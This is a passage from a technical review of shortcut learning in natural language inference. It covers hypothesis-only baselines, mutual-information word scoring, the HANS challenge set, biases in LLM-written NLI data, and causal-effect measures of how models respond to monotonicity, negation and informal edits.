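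McCoy and colleagues describe three rules that a model could learn from such data. Under the *lexical overlap heuristic*, a premise entails any hypothesis made of its words. The *subsequence heuristic* limits this to hypotheses that are unbroken stretches of the premise, and the *constituent heuristic* to those that are complete grammatical units within it. Each is a special case of the one before. In the MNLI training data, 2,158 pairs support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 contradict it. For the constituent heuristic, the counts are 1,004 and 58.

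A model may not learn much about word order even from the 261 exceptions. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these with a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise is negated.

### Classifiers that receive only the hypothesis

If the hypothesis alone reveals the label, a classifier should be able to predict the label without the premise. Gururangan and colleagues tested this with fastText, a simple classifier that uses only a text's words and adjacent word pairs. It reached 67.0% accuracy on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label gives 34.3%. On the two MNLI test sets it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, where always choosing the most common label gives about 35%.

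Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test with a neural network on ten datasets. On six of them, the network did better than always guessing the most common label. The gains were largest on SNLI and MNLI, where people had written the hypotheses on request, but some datasets built in other ways also let the network predict labels without the premise. On one dataset converted automatically from annotations of word meaning, it scored 86.6%, compared with 80.6% for the best published system that used the premise.

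A high score could also come from world knowledge. One of the ten datasets contains the hypothesis "People raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves", which a reader would doubt whatever the premise was. On that dataset, however, the network did no better than guessing. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested this explanation on FEVER, a dataset of claims to be checked against evidence. A classifier trained on the claims alone scored 57.3% with word representations learned from a large body of text and 54.1% with random ones, compared with 33.3% for guessing. General knowledge stored in the word representations therefore explains little of the classifier's success.

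These results concern classifiers that were not given the premise. To test models that were, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test sets into an "easy" part, which fastText had classified correctly without the premise, and a "hard" part, which it had misclassified. The best of three NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. They conclude that such models rely heavily on artifacts.

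The drop is large, but a model that merely reproduced fastText's answers would score zero on the hard part, so one that scores 72.7% must have got a good deal from the premise. Some of the drop may come from pairs that are unusual in ways that make them difficult for any reader. The hard part also has cues of its own. Removing the contradictions that contain "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so its presence becomes evidence against contradiction.

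### Scoring words by mutual information

Hypothesis-only accuracy does not identify the words responsible. The simplest way to find them is to compute p(l | w), the share of hypotheses containing the word w that have the label l. *Pointwise mutual information* compares this share with the label's overall frequency:

PMI(w, l) = log [p(w, l) / (p(w) p(l))] = log [p(l | w) / p(l)].

It is zero when the word tells us nothing about the label. Its weakness is that a word that occurs twice, both times in contradictions, gets the highest possible score. Gururangan and colleagues deal with this by adding 100 to every count before computing the score, which pulls rare words towards zero. Schuster and colleagues use *local mutual information*, which multiplies PMI by the frequency of the combination:

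LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log [p(l | w) / p(l)].

In FEVER, the highest-scoring word pair for refuted claims was "did not", followed by "yet to", "does not" and "refused to".

LMI has the opposite weakness, since very common phrases can score highly with only a slight preference for a label. Román Jaimes therefore replaces the frequency with its logarithm:

LF-LMI(w, l) = log count(w, l) × log [p(l | w) / p(l)].

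His counts from SNLI show the difference. "Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, almost always in a contradiction. "In the" occurs 33,127 times, 42% of them (about 13,900) in contradictions. The table below gives the scores, using natural logarithms and p(l) = 1/3. The third row is an invented phrase that occurs twice. The LMI column uses raw counts instead of probabilities, which does not affect the ranking.

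| Phrase | PMI | LMI | LF-LMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody is | ln(1.00 ÷ 0.333) = 1.10 | 1,784 × 1.10 ≈ 1,960 | 7.49 × 1.10 ≈ 8.2 |
| in the | ln(0.42 ÷ 0.333) = 0.23 | 13,900 × 0.23 ≈ 3,200 | 9.54 × 0.23 ≈ 2.2 |
| invented phrase | ln(1.00 ÷ 0.333) = 1.10 | 2 × 1.10 ≈ 2.2 | 0.69 × 1.10 ≈ 0.8 |

LMI ranks "in the" first among two-word phrases for contradiction, while LF-LMI ranks "nobody is" first. One of the top 15 phrases by LMI contains a negation word, compared with five of the top 15 by LF-LMI. Román Jaimes uses the LF-LMI ranking to choose which training examples to rebalance.

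He calls phrases like "in the" uninformative, which is true of any single sentence, but a model may not ignore them. A classifier that has no other evidence and guesses "contradiction" whenever a phrase appears would get about 1,190 more answers right with "nobody is", and about 2,870 more with "in the", than if it were right a third of the time. LF-LMI is better at finding habits that a person would recognize, while LMI is closer to what a classifier could gain from a phrase.

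### Searching for shortcuts nobody has named

These scores are computed from the data alone, without a trained model. In *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023) instead start from a model's predictions. They estimated how much each word in an input contributed to the answer of a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI. They then masked the words one at a time, starting with the least important, until the answer changed. The words still unmasked just before the change form a *trigger* for the original answer.

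To see whether a trigger works generally, they looked for it in ANLI, an NLI dataset deliberately made difficult for models. They classed it as a shortcut if it met three conditions:

- The model gives the triggered answer to more than 50% of the ANLI pairs that contain the trigger.
- When it gives that answer to MNLI pairs with the trigger, it is right more than 70% of the time.
- Its F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) is at least 5 points lower on ANLI pairs with the trigger than on ANLI as a whole.

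The search recovered the familiar negation words and found two triggers that Haraguchi and colleagues had not seen in earlier work, "soon" and "is always", both for neutral:

| Trigger in the hypothesis | Answer | Share of ANLI pairs given this answer | Correct when given in MNLI | Change in F1 on ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | contradiction | 80.3% | 99.3% | −9.0 |
| soon | neutral | 64.1% | 100.0% | −6.5 |
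| is, always | neutral | 60.8% | 96.6% | −5.2 |
| not | contradiction | 55.0% | 94.5% | −55.6 |

The result for "not" is striking, because the model's F1 on ANLI as a whole was 77.8. The evidence for "soon" is weaker, since the model may do somewhat worse on those pairs because reasoning about time is hard, and some of its "neutral" answers are presumably correct. Haraguchi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check the triggers against the model's actual reasoning. Their method also finds only particular words, so it cannot detect reliance on length or overlap.

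### NLI data written by language models

Language models now do much of the writing that crowd workers used to do. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave the original SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B and had each write hypotheses for a third of the training premises. BERT, trained on the hypotheses alone, reached 86% to 96% accuracy on the machine-written sets and 72% on the matching part of SNLI.

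The cause is repetition rather than poor labels. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 92.7% for SNLI. But "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in GPT-4's 133,629 training pairs, usually as something the people in the premise are not doing, and Mistral used "sitting on a bench" in the same way. A classifier that used only ten words as features exceeded 60% accuracy on each machine-written set, but barely beat always guessing the most common label on SNLI. SNLI's many writers presumably had more varied habits than a single model answering the same prompt.

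Some cues in hypotheses written by language models also appear in human-written ones. BERT trained on SNLI hypotheses did better on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on SNLI's own (72%). This may be partly because the models and the human writers were given the same instructions. In Llama's data, 95% of hypotheses containing "catch" were labeled neutral, and the instructions' example of a neutral hypothesis describes puppies running to catch a stick.

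Newer projects try to keep such cues out. In *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to write pairs that require knowledge of Southeast Asian cultures. For example, "Dan bought a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall" contradicts "Dan bought a bedding item", because Golden Pillow is a durian variety. Their prompt forbade contradictions made just by adding "not", words like "might" in neutral hypotheses, and length differences of more than four words between hypotheses for the same premise.

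They then filtered out pairs that a simple word-based classifier or an existing NLI model got right, and had GPT-5.2 rewrite them. Pairs that passed the first time form the "normal" set, and rewritten pairs that passed later form the "hard" set. To look for remaining cues, they tested two rules that ignore meaning. One predicts entailment for the highest word overlap, contradiction for the middle and neutral for the lowest, and the other does the same with length. The table gives their weighted F1 scores, which average the F1 for each label according to how common the label is:

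| Rule | Unfiltered | Normal set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap only | 56.95% | 54.09% | 39.66% |
| Hypothesis length only | 51.02% | 39.02% | 54.04% |

The first round of filtering hardly affected the overlap cue. The cue is much weaker in the hard set, but the length rule works better there than it did before filtering. Chomphooyod and colleagues attribute this to the hard set's surplus of entailments.

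They also report that two versions of the language model Gemma 3 scored only 21% to 29% without the premise, below the 33.3% expected from guessing, and conclude that the data are robust against simple artifacts. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Poliak and colleagues trained their classifier on each dataset, so it could learn that dataset's patterns, whereas a model given only a prompt cannot. "Neutral" is also a sensible answer when there is no premise, and a model that always gave it would have a weighted F1 of about 17% on balanced data.

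*Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) uses a classifier trained only on hypotheses to check a Hebrew benchmark for cues. The benchmark's contradictions come from editing entailed sentences by rule, and its developers dropped six rules, including verb negation, because the classifier could recognize the results. On four of the five sources in the finished data, the classifier does worse than always guessing the most common label. However, the neutral pairs combine a premise with a hypothesis written for a different document. Many of these pairs probably share few words, which the classifier cannot detect without the premise.

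### HANS

A test for reliance on word overlap must include both the premise and the hypothesis. McCoy and colleagues built one called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). For each of their three heuristics, they wrote five templates that produce entailments and five that do not, and generated 1,000 pairs from each. Every hypothesis consists entirely of words from the premise, so overlap gives no information about the label. For instance, "The senator near the lawyer danced" contains "the lawyer danced" but does not entail it.

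HANS uses nouns and verbs that fit together in any combination, so that a model cannot reject a hypothesis as absurd. When an example depends on a verb's grammar, the verb appears at least 50 times in MNLI in each relevant construction. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and a model's "neutral" and "contradiction" answers both count as non-entailment.

They tested four models trained on MNLI. BERT was the strongest, with 84% on MNLI's own test set. Its accuracy on HANS was:

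| Correct label | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 95% | 99% | 98% |
| Non-entailment | 16% | 4% | 16% |

This averages to 55%, compared with 50% for answering "entailment" every time. The sentences are somewhat hard for people too, as crowd workers got only 76% right. But they did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), so their errors did not favour either answer. BERT also seemed to have the necessary grammar. It wrongly predicted entailment every time for pairs like "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", although the same pretrained network did well on tests of subject-verb agreement, which require telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore attributed the failures mainly to the MNLI training data.

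Given "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", BERT correctly rejected "The doctor resigned" about half the time but always wrongly accepted "The lawyer danced". Both hypotheses are complete clauses of the premise, so the constituent heuristic alone cannot explain the difference.

### The same cue in HANS and in MNLI

Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with pairs from the MNLI development set in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words also occur in the premise. If overlap by itself caused the errors, models should do badly on both. Their accuracy on the non-entailed pairs was:

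| Model | HANS | High-overlap MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12.9% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.2% | 93.6% |

Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to other features of the sentences. To produce a non-entailment with complete overlap, the writer of a challenge set has to change something else. HANS uses passives and words like "probably", which are rare in such MNLI pairs and may themselves be hard for a model. They advise caution in using a challenge set to estimate the size of a problem.

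The MNLI figures may instead understate RoBERTa's reliance on overlap. A hypothesis with 80% overlap can still contain a new word, such as "not", and many of the exceptions to the overlap heuristic that McCoy and colleagues counted in the training data also involve negation. RoBERTa could therefore get some of the MNLI pairs right by using a negation shortcut to override the overlap shortcut. Neither the 93.6% nor the 56.2% is enough to establish whether it relies on overlap.

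In the mediation graph, let A now stand for high overlap, G for a gold label of entailment and Y for a prediction of entailment. Counts and mutual information measure the association between A and G in a dataset. They show that a cue is available to a model, but do not include the model's predictions, Y. Challenge set results include predictions and show that a model fails. In HANS, however, overlap is always complete, so the results cover A = 1 under both labels, but a controlled direct effect also requires predictions for A = 0.

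RoBERTa answered "entailment" to 43.8% of the non-entailed pairs in HANS and 6.4% of those in MNLI. If it gave the same answer to 5% (an invented figure) of comparable non-entailed pairs with little overlap, the direct effect of overlap would be about 39 points in HANS and 1 point in MNLI. This calculation assumes that one baseline suits both sets, but HANS needs a baseline with equally difficult grammar.

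For the HANS premise "Probably the artists saw the authors", one could compare the hypotheses "The artists saw the authors" and "The painters noticed the writers". Neither follows from the premise, and both require the reader to understand "probably", but only the first repeats the premise's words. If a model accepts only the first, word overlap is a likely cause, unless the model failed to connect "painters" with "artists".

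## Editing sentences while the gold label is held fixed or changed

Comparisons like this are slow to build by hand, because someone has to write both hypotheses and check whether each follows from the premise. Rozanova and colleagues avoid most of this work by using sentence pairs whose gold labels are determined by a rule.

### Monotonicity and word pairs

Brown sugar is a kind of sugar, so "I have some brown sugar" entails "I have some sugar". Negation reverses the direction of entailment. "I do not have any sugar" entails "I do not have any brown sugar", but not the reverse, because someone without brown sugar may still have white sugar.

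A sentence frame is *upward monotone* if a true sentence stays true when a more general term replaces the one in the gap, and *downward monotone* if it stays true when a more specific term does. "I have some ___" is upward monotone, and "I do not have any ___" is downward monotone. The number of negation words does not determine which kind a frame is. "All ___ study English" has none but is downward monotone, while "You can't live without ___" has two and is upward monotone. Rules of this kind belong to *natural logic*, an approach to inference that works on ordinary sentences without translating them into a formal language.

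When the premise and the hypothesis share a frame and differ only in the term that fills it, two facts settle the gold label:

| Frame | Premise has the more specific term (brown sugar, then sugar) | Premise has the more general term (sugar, then brown sugar) | Neither term includes the other (computer, then pomegranate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | entailment | non-entailment | non-entailment |
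| Downward | non-entailment | entailment | non-entailment |

In the first two columns, neither the frame nor the word pair predicts the label on its own, so a model has to combine them. Similarly, neither "not" nor the adjective alone predicts the sentiment in Eisenstein's balanced grammar.

*Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences in Neural NLI* (2021) introduced NLI-XY, a dataset of such examples. Its frames come from two earlier collections on monotonicity, and its word pairs are nouns or noun phrases, such as "fruit" and "raspberries". Each example has a gold label and labels for the monotonicity of the frame and the relation between the terms.

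### From arithmetic problems to sentence frames

The method for using these labels comes from Stolfo and colleagues' work on arithmetic word problems. In their causal graph, the text of a problem without its numbers contributes an operation, such as addition, and wording that doesn't affect the result. The operation and the numbers determine the correct result. The graph also has direct arrows from the wording and the numbers to the model's answer, because the model may respond to a familiar number such as 100 instead of the correct result.

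Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2023), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models*, adapted this graph to NLI, and their 2024 paper is a revised version of the same study. The frame takes the place of the problem text, and its monotonicity takes the place of the operation. The word pair takes the place of the numbers, with one extra step. Numbers enter a calculation themselves, but the two terms affect the gold label only through the relation between them. The 2024 graph has these paths:

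- Wanted: frame → monotonicity → gold label → prediction
- Wanted: word pair → relation → gold label → prediction
- Unwanted: frame → wording of the frame → prediction
- Unwanted: word pair → wording of the pair → prediction
- Unwanted: monotonicity → prediction, and relation → prediction

To measure an effect, Rozanova and colleagues take an example n, swap its frame or its word pair to get a second example n′, and record whether the model's answer changes:

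CP(n, n′) = 1 if the two answers differ, and 0 if they are the same.

The average of CP over a set of swaps is the *total causal effect* (TCE) if every swap changes the gold label, and the *direct causal effect* (DCE) if every swap preserves it:

TCE or DCE = (1/N) Σ CP(n, n′), where N is the number of swaps in the set.

A model that always answers correctly has a TCE of 1 and a DCE of 0. Stolfo and colleagues describe a model with a high TCE as sensitive and one with a low DCE as robust. The DCE can depend heavily on how hard the problems are. When the researchers changed the numbers in a problem without changing its result, GPT-3 Davinci-003 gave a different answer 17% of the time for problems with two numbers and 87% for problems with three.

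Stolfo and colleagues also used a second measure, based on probabilities. If g and g′ are the correct results before and after the edit, and P and P′ are the model's probabilities before and after, it is

½ × [(P(g) − P′(g)) / P′(g) + (P′(g′) − P(g′)) / P(g′)].

The two measures can give very different results. For edits to the numbers, under the probability-based measure, GPT-J-6B's TCE was about 30 times its DCE, and GPT-NeoX-20B's was about 1,000 times. Yet both models changed their answers almost as often when the correct result stayed the same as when it changed. The correct result had become more probable, but usually not probable enough to be the answer. Rozanova and colleagues measure only changes in the answer, so they would miss such a shift.

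### Four sets of swaps

Changing either the frame or the word pair, and either changing or preserving the label, gives four sets of swaps. Rozanova and colleagues started from 400 NLI-XY examples for each kind of swap and searched the dataset for all suitable partners:

| Effect | What changes | What stays the same | Number of swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCE of the frame | frame, monotonicity, gold label | word pair | 14,270 |
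| DCE of the frame's wording | frame | monotonicity, word pair, gold label | 20,910 |
| TCE of the word pair | word pair, relation, gold label | frame | 22,640 |
| DCE of the word pair's wording | word pair | relation, frame, gold label | 25,960 |

One label-changing word swap starts with the premise "There's a cat on the pc" and the hypothesis "There's a cat on the machine", then changes "pc" to "tree" and "machine" to "fruit tree". A pc is a machine, but not every tree is a fruit tree, so the label changes from entailment to non-entailment. A label-preserving swap starts with the premise "There are no students yet" and the hypothesis "There are no first-year students yet", then changes "students" to "people" and "first-year students" to "women". The premise entails the hypothesis both before and after this swap.

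Frame swaps are much less targeted. One turns "You can't live without fruit" into "All fruit study English". This is not a minimal edit, because it changes the topic, the grammar and how much sense the sentence makes, as well as the monotonicity.

### Results for eight models

They tested eight models, three of which are copies of others with further training on HELP, a dataset designed to improve performance on natural logic problems. HELP has only two labels, so they merged neutral and contradiction into "non-entailment" when scoring the models on MNLI. The table combines the effects with accuracy on the matched MNLI data:

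| Model and training data | Frame DCE | Frame TCE | Word-pair DCE | Word-pair TCE | MNLI accuracy, two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, SNLI | 0.412 | 0.468 | 0.341 | 0.350 | 62.0% |
| BERT-base, SNLI, then HELP | 0.406 | 0.485 | 0.332 | 0.361 | 62.7% |
| RoBERTa-large, MNLI | 0.107 | 0.081 | 0.343 | 0.613 | 94.1% |
| RoBERTa-large, MNLI, then HELP | 0.163 | 0.828 | 0.276 | 0.754 | 66.8% |
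| BART-large, MNLI | 0.136 | 0.130 | 0.342 | 0.618 | 94.0% |
| BART-large, MNLI, then HELP | 0.189 | 0.791 | 0.268 | 0.766 | 80.2% |
| RoBERTa-large, four NLI datasets | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.294 | 0.682 | 93.6% |
| InfoBERT, three NLI datasets | 0.127 | 0.176 | 0.291 | 0.674 | 94.3% |

RoBERTa-large trained on MNLI changes its answer after only 8% of the frame swaps that should change it. The model responds much more to the word pair. The 2023 version proposes that such models answer "entailment" whenever the premise has the more specific term, whatever the frame. This shortcut would be based on a property of meaning and would work well as long as most frames are upward monotone.

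Training on additional ordinary NLI data does not help. The RoBERTa model trained on four datasets has a frame TCE of 0.093, which is no higher than its DCE. After training on HELP, RoBERTa's frame TCE rises to 0.828, and its word-pair effects improve too. Rozanova and colleagues had not expected the word-pair improvement, because an earlier test of the network's internal state had found slightly less information about word relations after training on HELP.

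Training on HELP also lowers RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI from 94.1% to 66.8%, about what a model would score by always answering "non-entailment". Rozanova and colleagues suggest that discouraging shortcuts may lower benchmark scores, but that could explain the whole drop only if nearly all of RoBERTa's earlier success on MNLI came from shortcuts, which is hard to believe. It seems more likely that training on one narrow kind of sentence made the model worse at others. BART gained about as much from HELP but lost only half as much accuracy, so learning monotonicity did not require so large a loss.

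The BERT results look odd. It reaches only 76.6% on SNLI with two labels, while ELECTRA-small, with 14 million parameters, reaches 89% with three labels in *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*. The 2023 version warns that published models number their labels differently and that some labels could still be mixed up despite checks. BERT's effects are also close to what guessing would produce. A model that answered "entailment" at random 23% of the time would change its answer after about 35% of swaps of any kind, which matches both of BERT's word-pair figures.

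### Being wrong twice counts as sensitivity

The TCE does not measure whether the model's answers are correct. When there are only two possible answers and an edit changes the gold label, the model's answer changes if it is right both before and after the edit, or wrong both before and after.

If a model treats every frame as upward monotone, it predicts "non-entailment" for the premise "I do not have any sugar" and the hypothesis "I do not have any brown sugar", and "entailment" when the two terms are swapped. Both predictions are wrong, but the swap still adds to the model's word-pair TCE. Such double errors may account for part of RoBERTa's word-pair TCE of 0.613, since its low frame TCE suggests that it treats downward frames as upward monotone.

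If the frame TCE is 0.081, the model is right about exactly one of the two examples in 91.9% of swaps, so its accuracy over all the examples must lie between 46% and 54%. A low TCE therefore proves that the model does poorly, but a TCE of 0.828 is compatible with any accuracy from 9% to 91%. The high TCE after training on HELP probably does reflect correct answers, because training on the rule is unlikely to teach the model to reverse it. Reporting accuracy on the same swaps would show whether it does.

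The DCE is also ambiguous. RoBERTa changes its answer after 34% of the word swaps that preserve both the relation and the label, which could be caused by a shortcut based on particular words or by a gap in vocabulary. For example, a model that has learned that first-year students are students, but not that oysters are seafood, will answer correctly before the first pair is swapped for the second but may not afterward.

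### Signed differences cancel out

The 2023 version defined the total effect differently, as the average prediction after the swap minus the average prediction before it:

TCE = E[Y after] − E[Y before].

This looks like the total effect of adding a cue, but there the edit always goes in one direction. Frame swaps go in both directions. Suppose there are just two frames and two word pairs, which form four equally common examples, and that a model answers all of them correctly. Write 1 for "entailment" and 0 for "non-entailment":

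| Original frame | Premise term, hypothesis term | Answer before | Answer after swapping the frame | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I have some ___ | brown sugar, sugar | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| I have some ___ | sugar, brown sugar | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| I do not have any ___ | brown sugar, sugar | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| I do not have any ___ | sugar, brown sugar | 1 | 0 | −1 |

A perfect model answers "entailment" half the time before the swap and half the time afterwards, so its signed effect is zero. A model that always answered "entailment" would also get zero, but its change rate would be 0, while the perfect model's is 1. Signed differences would also make the direct effect misleading, because a model that switched from "entailment" to "non-entailment" as often as the reverse would appear perfectly robust, however often it switched.

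The mistake seems to have been only in the formula, because the 2024 version defines TCE and DCE as change rates "in the way that they are concretely calculated" and reports the same word-pair results as the 2023 version. The 2023 text also allows the frame to change regardless of monotonicity when measuring the TCE, but its table of swaps requires both the monotonicity and the label to change.

Another option would have been to keep the signs and report each direction separately. In the example, moving from an upward to a downward frame has an effect of −1 when the premise has the more specific term and +1 when it has the more general one. These figures would also show whether a model is biased towards one answer, which a change rate does not show.

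### Why TCE minus DCE is not the indirect effect

Rozanova and colleagues list the difference between TCE and DCE for each model. For RoBERTa after HELP, the difference for frames is 0.828 − 0.163 = 0.665. They use it only as a guide and do not claim that it equals the part of the effect that passes through the gold label. Stolfo and colleagues likewise compare the two quantities "to get a sense" of an influence they cannot measure.

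Subtracting a direct effect from a total effect requires both to describe the same population of examples, but here the two rates come from different sets of swaps. An unrelated word pair such as "computer" and "pomegranate" has the gold label non-entailment in every frame, so no frame swap can change its label. Unrelated pairs therefore never enter the frame TCE, but they are eligible for the frame DCE. They are presumably also the easiest pairs. If they made up a third of the label-preserving swaps and never changed the model's answer, a DCE of 0.10 would correspond to 0.15 among the related pairs, which are the ones the TCE covers.

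The TCE also differs slightly from a total effect. Stolfo and colleagues' equations draw the new numbers at random, whether or not the result changes, but their experiments select edits that change it. With up to 300 possible results, a random draw will usually change the result anyway, but with two labels, a random swap will often leave the label unchanged. The effect of a randomly chosen frame would then be a mixture of the TCE and the DCE, weighted by how often each kind of swap occurs.

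Even with perfectly matched examples, change rates do not add up. Suppose that new wording alone would flip a model's answer in 30% of swaps, that a change of monotonicity alone would flip it in 80%, that these happen independently, and that two flips cancel. The DCE is then 0.30, and the TCE is

0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.62.

The difference is 0.32, far below the 0.80 that monotonicity contributes. Under these assumptions, the contribution equals (TCE − DCE) / (1 − 2 × DCE). But for RoBERTa's word pairs after HELP, this formula gives 0.478 / 0.448, or about 1.07, and a share cannot exceed 1. Either the assumptions are wrong for that model or the two sets of swaps are not comparable.

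If new wording flipped the answer in 60% of swaps instead of 30%, the TCE would be 0.44 and the DCE 0.60, so a TCE below the DCE doesn't indicate a miscalculation. The TCE was lower for RoBERTa trained on MNLI (0.081, against a DCE of 0.107) and for BART (0.130, against 0.136). Rozanova and colleagues attribute the RoBERTa result to sampling, since they drew the two sets separately. If all the swaps were independent, RoBERTa's gap would be about eight standard errors, far too large for chance. But each set came from only 400 starting examples, and if all swaps from the same starting example tended to turn out alike, the gap would be little more than one standard error.

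The 2023 version acknowledges that two of the unwanted arrows remain unmeasured, the direct ones from monotonicity and from the word relation to the prediction. The table of gold labels offers ways to measure them. With an unrelated word pair, changing an upward frame to a downward one changes the monotonicity but keeps the label at non-entailment. In an upward frame, replacing "sugar" and "brown sugar" with "computer" and "pomegranate" changes the relation but not the label. In either case, one would have to compare the result with the DCE, because the wording also changes.

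Changing both monotonicity and the word relation at once would test the suspected shortcut more directly. "I have some brown sugar" entails "I have some sugar", and "I do not have any sugar" entails "I do not have any brown sugar". A model that relies only on which term is more specific would predict "entailment" for the first pair and "non-entailment" for the second, even though the correct label is the same for both. The DCE sets contain no such changes because they hold both properties fixed.

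### Removing negation in five languages

Natural logic covers only sentences that share a frame. In *A Multilingual Benchmark for Probing Negation-Awareness with Minimal Pairs*, Hartmann, de Lhoneux and colleagues (2021) instead edited ordinary NLI examples in English, German, French, Bulgarian and Chinese. The examples came from XNLI, a test set collected in the same way as MNLI and translated by people. They found sentences with exactly one negation cue, removed the cue, repaired the grammar, and had annotators label the result.

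Removing a negation changes the label of some pairs but not others. "My grandfather was not a nice man" contradicts "My grandpa was the nicest guy you'll ever meet!", but without "not" the pair is neutral. In another pair, it follows that the rabbis saw the signs whether or not they were impressed by them, so the label stays the same. To check that the edits had not produced strange sentences, Hartmann and colleagues measured the probability that the multilingual language model mBERT assigned to the words. For English, the average was 0.36 before editing and 0.37 afterwards, and the changes in the other languages were equally small.

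The new labels also help show how often the label depends on negation. Joshi and colleagues estimated from 20 examples that negation is necessary for the label about 80% of the time. Among English contradictions with a negation cue, removing the cue changed the label in 87% of cases. In the other languages, the figure was between 77% and 89%. These figures may be slightly off because Hartmann and colleagues discarded sentences that were hard to rewrite or that contradicted themselves without the negation.

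Joshi and colleagues did not estimate sufficiency, but English pairs into which Hossain and colleagues inserted "not" provide some evidence about it. The insertion turned 66% of entailments into contradictions, but only 14% of neutral pairs. This fits the idea that the effect of "not" on the label depends on the other words.

Hartmann and colleagues then trained mBERT on English MNLI and tested it in all five languages. The table covers label-changing removals that left no negation in either sentence. It gives the percentage of cases in which the model was right after the removal, among those where it had been right before:

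| Label before → after | English | German | French | Bulgarian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction → entailment | 71.5 | 63.4 | 71.4 | 65.1 | 41.0 |
| Contradiction → neutral | 54.5 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 50.0 | 34.4 |
| Entailment → contradiction | 65.0 | 57.1 | 58.8 | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Neutral → contradiction | 42.9 | 6.7 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 26.9 |

The last row probably rests on few examples, since one success in fifteen would give 6.7%. In the second row, where English contradictions became neutral, mBERT changed its answer in 74.5% of cases, but in 20% of cases it changed to "entailment". A change rate such as a TCE would count those errors as successes.

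Comparing insertion with removal gives some evidence that mBERT treats "not" as a shortcut to "contradiction". After Hossain and colleagues inserted "not", mBERT correctly labeled 84.7% of the entailments that had become contradictions, but only 33.9% of the contradictions that had become entailments. A tendency to answer "contradiction" when "not" appears would make the first change easy and the second hard. Difficulty may explain part of the gap, since negated entailments tend to be harder than negated contradictions. When negation was removed, the two accuracies were much closer, at 71.5% for contradictions that became entailments and 65.0% for the reverse.

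Hartmann and colleagues also tested removing negation words without changing the gold label. In every language except English, accuracy fell most on contradictions, as one would expect if the model had been relying on the negation to identify them. In English, accuracy fell most on neutral pairs and the model predicted "contradiction" too often, which seems the opposite of what removing a negation word should cause.

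They propose that some edits introduced a second cue. If both sentences contain a negation and an editor removes one, only one sentence still has a negation, and earlier studies had found that models treat such a mismatch as a sign of contradiction. About 29% of the edited examples had this mismatch. Without them, the loss on contradictions that stayed contradictions grew in all five languages. The mismatch had hidden part of the model's reliance on the cue that the edit removed.

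### Slang, emoji and filler words

Edits that preserve the label can also involve words that no NLI model could have learned to associate with one. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* rewrote SNLI and MNLI examples in three ways. It replaced formal expressions with slang ("going to" with "gonna"), replaced common nouns and verbs with emoji, or added a filler such as "no cap" or "deadass" to the end of the hypothesis. Accuracy on SNLI was:

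| Model | Original | Slang | Emoji | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small | 89.1% | 88.0% | 80.9% | 80.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | 93.1% | 92.8% | 85.1% | 89.8% |

A drop in accuracy sets a minimum for the DCE. ELECTRA lost 8.9 percentage points when the filler appeared, so at least 8.9% of its answers changed. The true rate may be higher, because changes from wrong to right cancel changes from right to wrong, and changes from one wrong answer to another do not affect accuracy.

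ELECTRA's errors after fillers lean towards contradiction. It labelled 14% of entailments and 17% of neutral pairs as contradictions, compared with 4% and 9% when the edit was an emoji. For example, it labelled "boys play football deadass" as contradicting a premise about two boys playing football. None of the fillers occurs in the SNLI or MNLI training data, so the model cannot have learned a statistical link between them and contradiction. The fillers therefore have a direct effect that bypasses the gold label, but it is not a shortcut based on an annotation artifact. Unfamiliarity is a more likely cause, since ELECTRA's accuracy on these examples recovered to 89.4% after training that included fillers.

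Replacing words with emoji may not always preserve the label. The same emoji can stand for "man", "boy" or "guy", so if a contradiction depends on the difference between a man and a boy, replacing both words with that emoji removes the contradiction. ELECTRA also cannot process most emoji. In 93.6% of the edited examples, it received at least one "unknown" marker in place of a word, so many of its errors come from missing information.

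### Two ways to say that Larry stopped the car

Researchers sometimes disagree about whether an edit changes the label. "Larry stopped the car" and "Larry caused the car to stop" describe the same outcome, but the longer sentence suggests that he did something unusual, such as jumping in front of it. Linguists explain this by the *M-heuristic*, the principle that listeners infer an unusual situation when a speaker avoids the ordinary expression.

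Butnaru, Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice*, turned the contrast into an NLI test with 188 items, most built from 15 verbs such as "melt", "break" and "open". In each hypothesis, the person acted either "in a normal, direct way" or "in an unusual or indirect way". They expect "The chef melted the butter" to entail the first hypothesis and contradict the second, and "The chef caused the butter to melt" to do the opposite.

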